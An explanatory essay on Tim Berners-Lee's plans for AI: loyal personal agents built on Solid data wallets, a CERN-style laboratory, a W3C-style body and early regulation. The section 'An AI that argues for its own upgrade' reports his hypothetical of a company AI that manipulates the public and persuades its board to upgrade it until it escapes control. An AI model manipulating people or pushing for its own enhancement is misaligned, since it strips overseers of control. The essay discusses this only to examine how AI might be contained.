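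Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a similar duty for online companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that people depend on these companies much as they depend on doctors and lawyers, because they hand over sensitive information and cannot check what happens to it. He concluded that the companies should owe duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though lighter ones than a doctor's. A social network could still sell advertising, but could not use what it knew about people to manipulate them. In 2018 Senator Brian Schatz introduced a bill to make such duties law, but Congress did not pass it.

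Lina Khan, before she led the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School attacked the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that company directors already owe a duty to shareholders, who profit when a platform exploits its users. A serious duty of loyalty to users would forbid much of the behaviour that Facebook's income depended on, so they expected any duty compatible with its business to be weak. They also feared that the proposal would distract from breaking up dominant companies or restricting targeted advertising. Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would take priority.

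He is right about which duty would prevail in court, but a company funded by advertising would still have a strong incentive to interpret its duty to users as narrowly as possible. Charlie could avoid that problem if its users paid for it, but Inrupt has chosen a different business model.

### Who would pay for Charlie

Inrupt plans to supply Charlie through banks, phone companies, retailers and other institutions. When Thompson asked why people should trust Inrupt with their data, its chief executive, John Bruce, replied that they wouldn't need to. Inrupt can't see the data, he said, and people already trust their banks because "they've got your money".

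But banks and retailers have their own products to sell. Devendran begins his pitch for the new server with Amazon's estimate that its AI shopping assistant brought in an extra $12 billion of purchases in a year. He also says that the company using the server builds the AI agent into its own software, so that the company "governs which agents interact with consumer data". A customer could therefore refuse the company's agent but might not be able to use a different one.

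Bruce (2025) suggests in *Why Agentic Wallets™?* that people might have one Charlie for travel and another for money, each supplied by a business in that industry. This is very different from the single Charlie who knows everything about Bob. The family planning a holiday might get their Charlie from a travel company that wants to fill its own hotels. They would then need the duty of loyalty to protect them from the company that paid for their Charlie.

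Bruce's best argument is that these institutions have their own reason to treat customers well. If people run their lives through a general chatbot, the chatbot's maker comes between a bank and its customers, and a trustworthy Charlie would help the bank keep those customers. That gives the bank a reason to guard their data, but it could guard the data and still recommend its own mortgage.

### Few users so far

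Institutions have been interested in Solid for years, but their projects have produced little. ITPro's *Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee launches Solid privacy platform for enterprises* named the BBC, the National Health Service and NatWest bank as early adopters. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, authorised data wallets for all its citizens, according to Inrupt. As of 2025, however, the wallets had about 1,000 active users in a region of nearly seven million people. The BBC tried out wallets in a "watch party" pilot that never left testing, though Berners-Lee told The Verge that the demonstration worked with real people. Inrupt's 2026 announcements about Charlie and the new server give no user numbers.

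Part of the trouble was technical. Replying to a message Berners-Lee sent to a W3C mailing list in July 2022, Carvalho, a web developer, found Solid innovative but listed bugs and a "steep learning curve" among its drawbacks. According to the Solid project's own guide to Solid26, its first annual release of the specifications, developers previously had no single, clearly defined version ready to build on.

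The larger obstacle is that a wallet is little use until many services can read it, and services have little reason to support it until many people have one. The web had the same problem in 1993, and being free helped it overcome that. Solid is also free to use, but it has to replace services that already work, whereas the early web mostly offered people something new.

### Do people want the work of control?

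The Verge's interviewer told Berners-Lee that people say in surveys that they care about privacy and then open Instagram. The interviewer added that Apple customers who keep their passwords out of its cloud forget them and go to a shop to demand a reset. Berners-Lee replied that "it's really hard to tell what users are going to do". He said that users never asked for Europe's cookie pop-ups, which he blamed on a badly written law.

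He also conceded that most people will want someone else to look after their data. Solid's users would still have to trust a provider, he said, but one that stored the data in a standard, interoperable way. Data sovereignty in this sense means being able to choose a provider and switch to another, which is much easier than running a server at home. His ideal is to keep both the data and the AI on the user's own device.

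People do use controls that are easy enough. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and the analytics firm Flurry found that most people refused. Wallet users would have to make harder decisions, such as whether to let a travel agent see last year's medical records, and make them more often. Charlie could make many of these decisions for them, but then they would have to trust its judgement about privacy as well as its advice.

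### Rules for interoperability

Berners-Lee thinks some companies will share data with wallets voluntarily. He imagines an AI that keeps a record of everything its user orders from DoorDash, a food delivery company, and from its rivals. With the full record, the AI could recommend better meals, and it might favour whichever service shared its data. A small rival would have good reason to share, but the market leader already has the biggest record and would help its competitors by sharing it.

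Tom's Hardware similarly objects that nothing forces Google or Meta to adopt Solid, and quotes Berners-Lee's hope that "the existing systems will fade to a certain extent" as people get excited about new ones. But when The Verge asked whether market forces alone could make services interoperable, he said, "I cannot see it happening with market forces," and mentioned the historian Yuval Noah Harari's suggestion of rules that require interoperability.

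The European Union already has laws that give people some control over their data. Since 2018, its data protection law has let people obtain much of the data they have given a company in a form that other software can read. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to provide such data continuously and in real time, and requires dominant messaging services to connect with rivals that ask. The Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, lets owners of connected devices have their data sent to another company, which addresses Berners-Lee's complaint about smartwatches. These laws could help people fill a data wallet, but they don't require platforms to use it. Platforms keep working from their own copies of the data, whereas Solid is designed for apps to work from the user's copy.

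Opening up data also carries risks. In the 2010s Facebook let outside apps collect information about their users' friends, and the developer of a personality quiz passed the data of up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken the quiz, to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A data wallet containing friends' messages and photographs could expose those friends in the same way, so interoperability rules would also have to limit what an app may do with information about people who never gave it permission.

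## An international laboratory for AI, and rules made in time

A data wallet can limit what an AI learns about its user, but it doesn't affect how powerful the AI becomes or who controls it. Berners-Lee wants international institutions and early regulation to address power and control. He bases his case for the institutions on CERN, where he invented the web. He explains in The Guardian that he wrote the code on a single computer in a small room there, and that he finds it hard to imagine a big technology company sharing the web for no commercial reward.

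Companies sometimes give technology away. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's LLMs, and its rivals built their products on it. More often, doing so helps the company earn money elsewhere, as Android brings phone users to Google's search engine. Public institutions don't always give their technology away either, and the University of Minnesota charged for Gopher.

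CERN could give the web away partly because it was a sideline. According to The New Yorker, a supervisor wrote "vague but exciting" on Berners-Lee's proposal and let him pursue it alongside his job. A laboratory founded to build AI would have to give away the main thing its members had paid for. CERN also had little reason to keep looking after the web. *Tim Berners-Lee* (Shears, 2025), a review of his memoir, quotes his feeling that the web "would be a distraction" to a laboratory whose core mission was physics. W3C took over the web's standards instead, with companies as paying members.

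### What CERN's convention required

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars military work and requires that results "be published or otherwise made generally available". CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) describes the web's release as "arguably" a consequence of this rule, but also as a deliberate decision.

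Article II can't fully explain why CERN gave the web software away. CERN's managers first considered charging for it, which the rule would have allowed, since a program on sale to everyone is still generally available. The directors also wrote that the release set no precedent, which suggests they didn't think the convention required it. The rule probably mattered more through the habit of openness it encouraged. CERN's physicists had published their results for decades, and CERN Courier describes how openness became the norm in all the laboratory's work. An AI laboratory could copy Article II into its founding treaty, but it would need time to develop the same habit.

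### Three bodies with little power

Berners-Lee has called for three different institutions:

| Institution | What it would do | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| A non-profit research body like CERN (The Guardian) | Drive international AI research | None, except through what it chose to share |
| A neutral institution for AI safety (Berners-Lee's article for his publisher) | Bring leading researchers together to build guardrails and keep AI's goals in line with humanity's | He specifies none |
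| A counterpart to W3C (The Verge and AFP) | Bring companies together to collaborate, as W3C does on web standards | None, if its standards were voluntary like W3C's |

Berners-Lee tends to combine the ideas of a laboratory and rules. He told The Verge that a CERN for AI could speed up development and also "build containers around it" to stop AI running away. He said that governments or philanthropists could pay for it, and that it could invite the people who have already expressed concern. He did not say what would happen if a company declined the invitation.

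In a June 2026 AFP interview carried by New Vision, Berners-Lee said that AI has nothing like W3C and that its pioneers therefore miss the benefits of collaboration. That was no longer quite true, because in December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had given a new foundation, under the non-profit Linux Foundation, tools for connecting AI agents to other software. The new foundation does some of the work for agents that W3C does for browsers, but it has no mandate to contain AI.

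### An AI that argues for its own upgrade

The safety institution is Berners-Lee's answer to the risk that people will lose control of AI. He thinks people should listen to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two AI pioneers who have voiced grave concerns, though he isn't worried about sentient robots turning on their creators. In the article for his publisher, he imagines an AI that runs a company's public relations and becomes persuasive enough to manipulate the public. An AI chief executive could choose goals that conflict with humanity's interests. It could also "argue for its own system to be upgraded", becoming more intelligent until it was out of control. He concludes that "the AI must be contained", and that an arms race between companies or nations can't achieve this.

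The example is troubling because every step could look like good business. A board that had seen profits rise under the AI would be inclined to approve the upgrade. A technical container, such as a computer with no internet connection, would not help much, because this AI works by persuading people. Somebody with no stake in the company's profits would need the power to refuse the upgrade, and Berners-Lee does not say who. He also does not expect fixed rules to be enough. He told The New Yorker that Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obeyed built-in laws, had failed to anticipate an AI that nobody could bind to deterministic rules.

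### Containing AI and giving it away

CERN can publish what it learns about particles without giving anyone an accelerator, but a trained AI model is both the research result and the machine. The fullest way to share a model is to publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and change it. Users can then remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back, just as CERN couldn't have recalled the web's code after 1993. A research body that strictly followed CERN's convention might have to release the systems that the safety institution was trying to contain.

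Berners-Lee doesn't resolve this. Neither of his essays takes a position on openly released models, and he doesn't discuss them with The Verge.

People who have designed such laboratories in detail have moved away from CERN's openness. *CERN for AI*, a plan from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, combines several levels of security with "an adaptive approach to open source". In the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), the laboratory would share its most advanced models only under the supervision of an international inspectorate. A laboratory could also publish its safety methods and test results but keep the weights of its strongest models secret, which would be safer but would not give AI away as CERN gave away the web.

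### What W3C could and couldn't do

W3C's early record shows that a body without legal powers can achieve a lot when its members want the same thing. In the late 1990s, Microsoft and Netscape were each pushing their own version of HTML, the language of web pages. Some engineers asked why they needed a consortium when they could compete. Berners-Lee told The New Yorker that the companies changed their minds when they realised the whole market would be much bigger if they cooperated. W3C kept the web from splitting into incompatible versions, and its members later agreed not to sue one another over web technology.

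The World Wide Web Consortium had less influence when its members disagreed about what the web was for. In 2004 a group of browser developers lost a vote on the future of HTML and set up a rival standards body. The rival body's version prevailed, and Berners-Lee backed a reconciliation. The rival body has been in charge of the HTML standard since 2019.

The worst dispute concerned copy protection for video. In 2012 Netflix and other members proposed what became Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard way for browsers to work with separate software that unlocks encrypted films. That software enforces digital rights management (DRM), technical limits on what people can do with a film. Cory Doctorow, who represented the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that DRM would create security flaws, hinder accessibility and make browsers depend on modules sold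 by Microsoft and Google. American law also lets companies take legal action against people who bypass DRM for legitimate reasons, such as security research.

EFF offered to drop its objection if W3C's members promised to use those laws only alongside another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. W3C's leaders refused, according to Doctorow's resignation letter for EFF, and Berners-Lee overrode every objection from members. He announced his decision on 6 July 2017, as InfoQ (2017) reported, and opponents launched the first appeal against a director's decision in W3C's history. W3C (2017) recorded 108 votes for EME, 57 against and 20 abstentions, from a membership of more than 400. EFF resigned after the appeal failed.

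Berners-Lee accepted much of the case against DRM. In W3C's *On EME in HTML5* he wrote that it stops people making backups and puts security researchers at risk of "dire punishment". He approved the EME standard because he thought a refusal would change nothing, since W3C "does not have any power to forbid anything". He expected that browser makers would add DRM anyway, or that film companies would move viewers into apps that could watch them more closely. A browser could at least run the DRM software in a sandbox, a sealed-off space that limits the harm it can do. But he admitted that the standard did not define how much protection the sandbox had to provide.

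His critics thought he underrated his own influence. Zak Rogoff of the campaign Defective by Design, quoted in a reader's comment under the post, argued that a refusal would have shown Netflix, Google and the others that a prominent figure was willing to stand up to them. Matthew Butterick, a typographer and lawyer, makes the broader charge in *Please go away, Tim Berners-Lee* that large companies could afford W3C's dues and had enough staff to fill its committees, yet faced no consequences if they ignored the standards they had helped to make. Berners-Lee told The New Yorker that "it was a rotten time", but his memoir leaves the dispute out.

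A W3C for AI would have the same weakness. Companies would probably agree on standards that made their products work together, because they would all benefit. They would have less reason to accept a costly limit on what their AI could do. Berners-Lee defended EME by arguing that it is better to improve something than to refuse and be ignored. That would then be an argument for approving weak containers.

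### What a CERN for AI would cost

CERN has no commercial competitors, because no company builds rival particle colliders. Its budget is about 1.4 billion Swiss francs a year. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost of an AI version at €30–35 billion over the first three years, roughly seven times as much per year. The think tank's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that the laboratory would probably need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to match the leading companies by 2026. Even then it might fall behind, since Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on AI.

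Studying how to govern AI costs far less than building it. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an institute with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, around a thousandth of the think tank's figure. The scholars would work out basic concepts for governing AI, as RAND Corporation researchers worked out concepts such as deterrence for nuclear weapons. But they could not test how to contain a leading model unless a company gave them access to one.

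### Who would join

Many of the plans come from Europe and aim to make Europe more competitive. The European research network CLAIRE, in *CERN for AI*, has promoted the idea since 2018. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) recommends that mid-sized economies pool their computing power and build their own advanced models. These countries have an obvious reason to join, but their laboratory would be one more competitor in the arms race that Berners-Lee wants to end.

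A neutral institution would need the United States and China to take part, but both see AI as a source of military power. CERN avoids that problem by staying out of military work, but its convention still lets member states withhold information when they think sharing it would harm their security. Governments could apply that exception to almost anything important in AI.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the politically realistic version of such a laboratory would do little for safety because it would trail the leading companies. It says that pausing development and merging those companies' work would help much more, but their chief executives would never agree. The post recommends starting with a treaty that sets red lines, followed by an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This assumes that AI safety needs enforcement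 more than research. Berners-Lee's call for researchers to build guardrails suggests that the research is also unfinished. If he is right, inspectors would have no reliable way to tell whether a model was safe.

Under the Future of Life Institute's design, only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could import large numbers of AI chips, and a single international facility would train the most advanced models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to today's safe applications. Either plan would give an international body the power that Berners-Lee leaves out, but would require much more of governments.

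In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage blames the lack of progress on the absence of a detailed plan that suits the interests of companies and countries. Some company leaders sound willing. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, as quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). But each company can give that answer while waiting for the others. Berners-Lee named Hassabis as a possible ally, but when The Verge asked Berners-Lee whether he could get the leaders of AI into a room and persuade them to accept limits, he said, "It's really hard. I don't see it happening."

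### What governments have set up

Governments have created smaller and weaker bodies. In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared a plan for AI "gigafactories" (very large data centres) to CERN. Experts quoted in Research Professional News' *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* (2025) welcomed it. Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* rejects the comparison because CERN rests on an international treaty, takes only public money, and is independent of industry and any single organisation, including the Commission. The gigafactories rely partly on private investors. In February 2026, in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*, two AI professors were still calling for a single European research centre modelled on CERN.

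CERN itself signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral in October 2026. They plan to train a model on billions of simulated particle collisions and have not disclosed a budget, according to Constantin (2026) in *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*. The model is a tool for physicists and is unrelated to containing AI.

In August 2025, the United Nations agreed to create a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, and to hold a regular dialogue between governments. Britain, Japan and several other countries have institutes that study AI safety and test models, largely with the developers' cooperation. The panel and the institutes come closest to the neutral ground Berners-Lee wants, but neither can order a company to contain a model.

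### A decade of catching up

Berners-Lee warns in The Guardian against repeating the "decade-long game of catchup" that policymakers played with social media. He writes that the time to decide how to govern AI "was yesterday". In the European Union, the delay with social media was longer than a decade. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and the EU's main law on harmful content, the Digital Services Act, began to apply to the largest platforms in 2023.

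The EU has been quicker with AI. The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and the act became law in August 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm, which covers part of Berners-Lee's public relations example. Since August 2025 developers of the most capable new models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. The EU had made many of its decisions before his essay appeared in September 2025.

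Enforcement has been slower. The Commission's power to fine those developers began in August 2026. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect the same month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to sixteen months, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

His complaint fits the United States better, since Congress has passed no general law on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The day after Berners-Lee's essay came out, California enacted a law requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a June 2026 executive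 order directs the National Security Agency to define a threshold for AI's cyber capabilities and share it with developers.

In 1980, the British academic David Collingridge pointed out that regulators who act early know little about a technology's effects, but that the technology is much harder to change by the time they understand them. Berners-Lee described a similar difficulty to The Verge, saying that regulators might be dealing with jobs in one industry one moment and worrying about superintelligence the next. The EU passed the AI Act first and left many of the technical details for later, which let it act early but also contributed to the delay over high-risk uses. Neither the AI Act nor California's law gives a personal AI the general duty of loyalty that Berners-Lee wants for Charlie.
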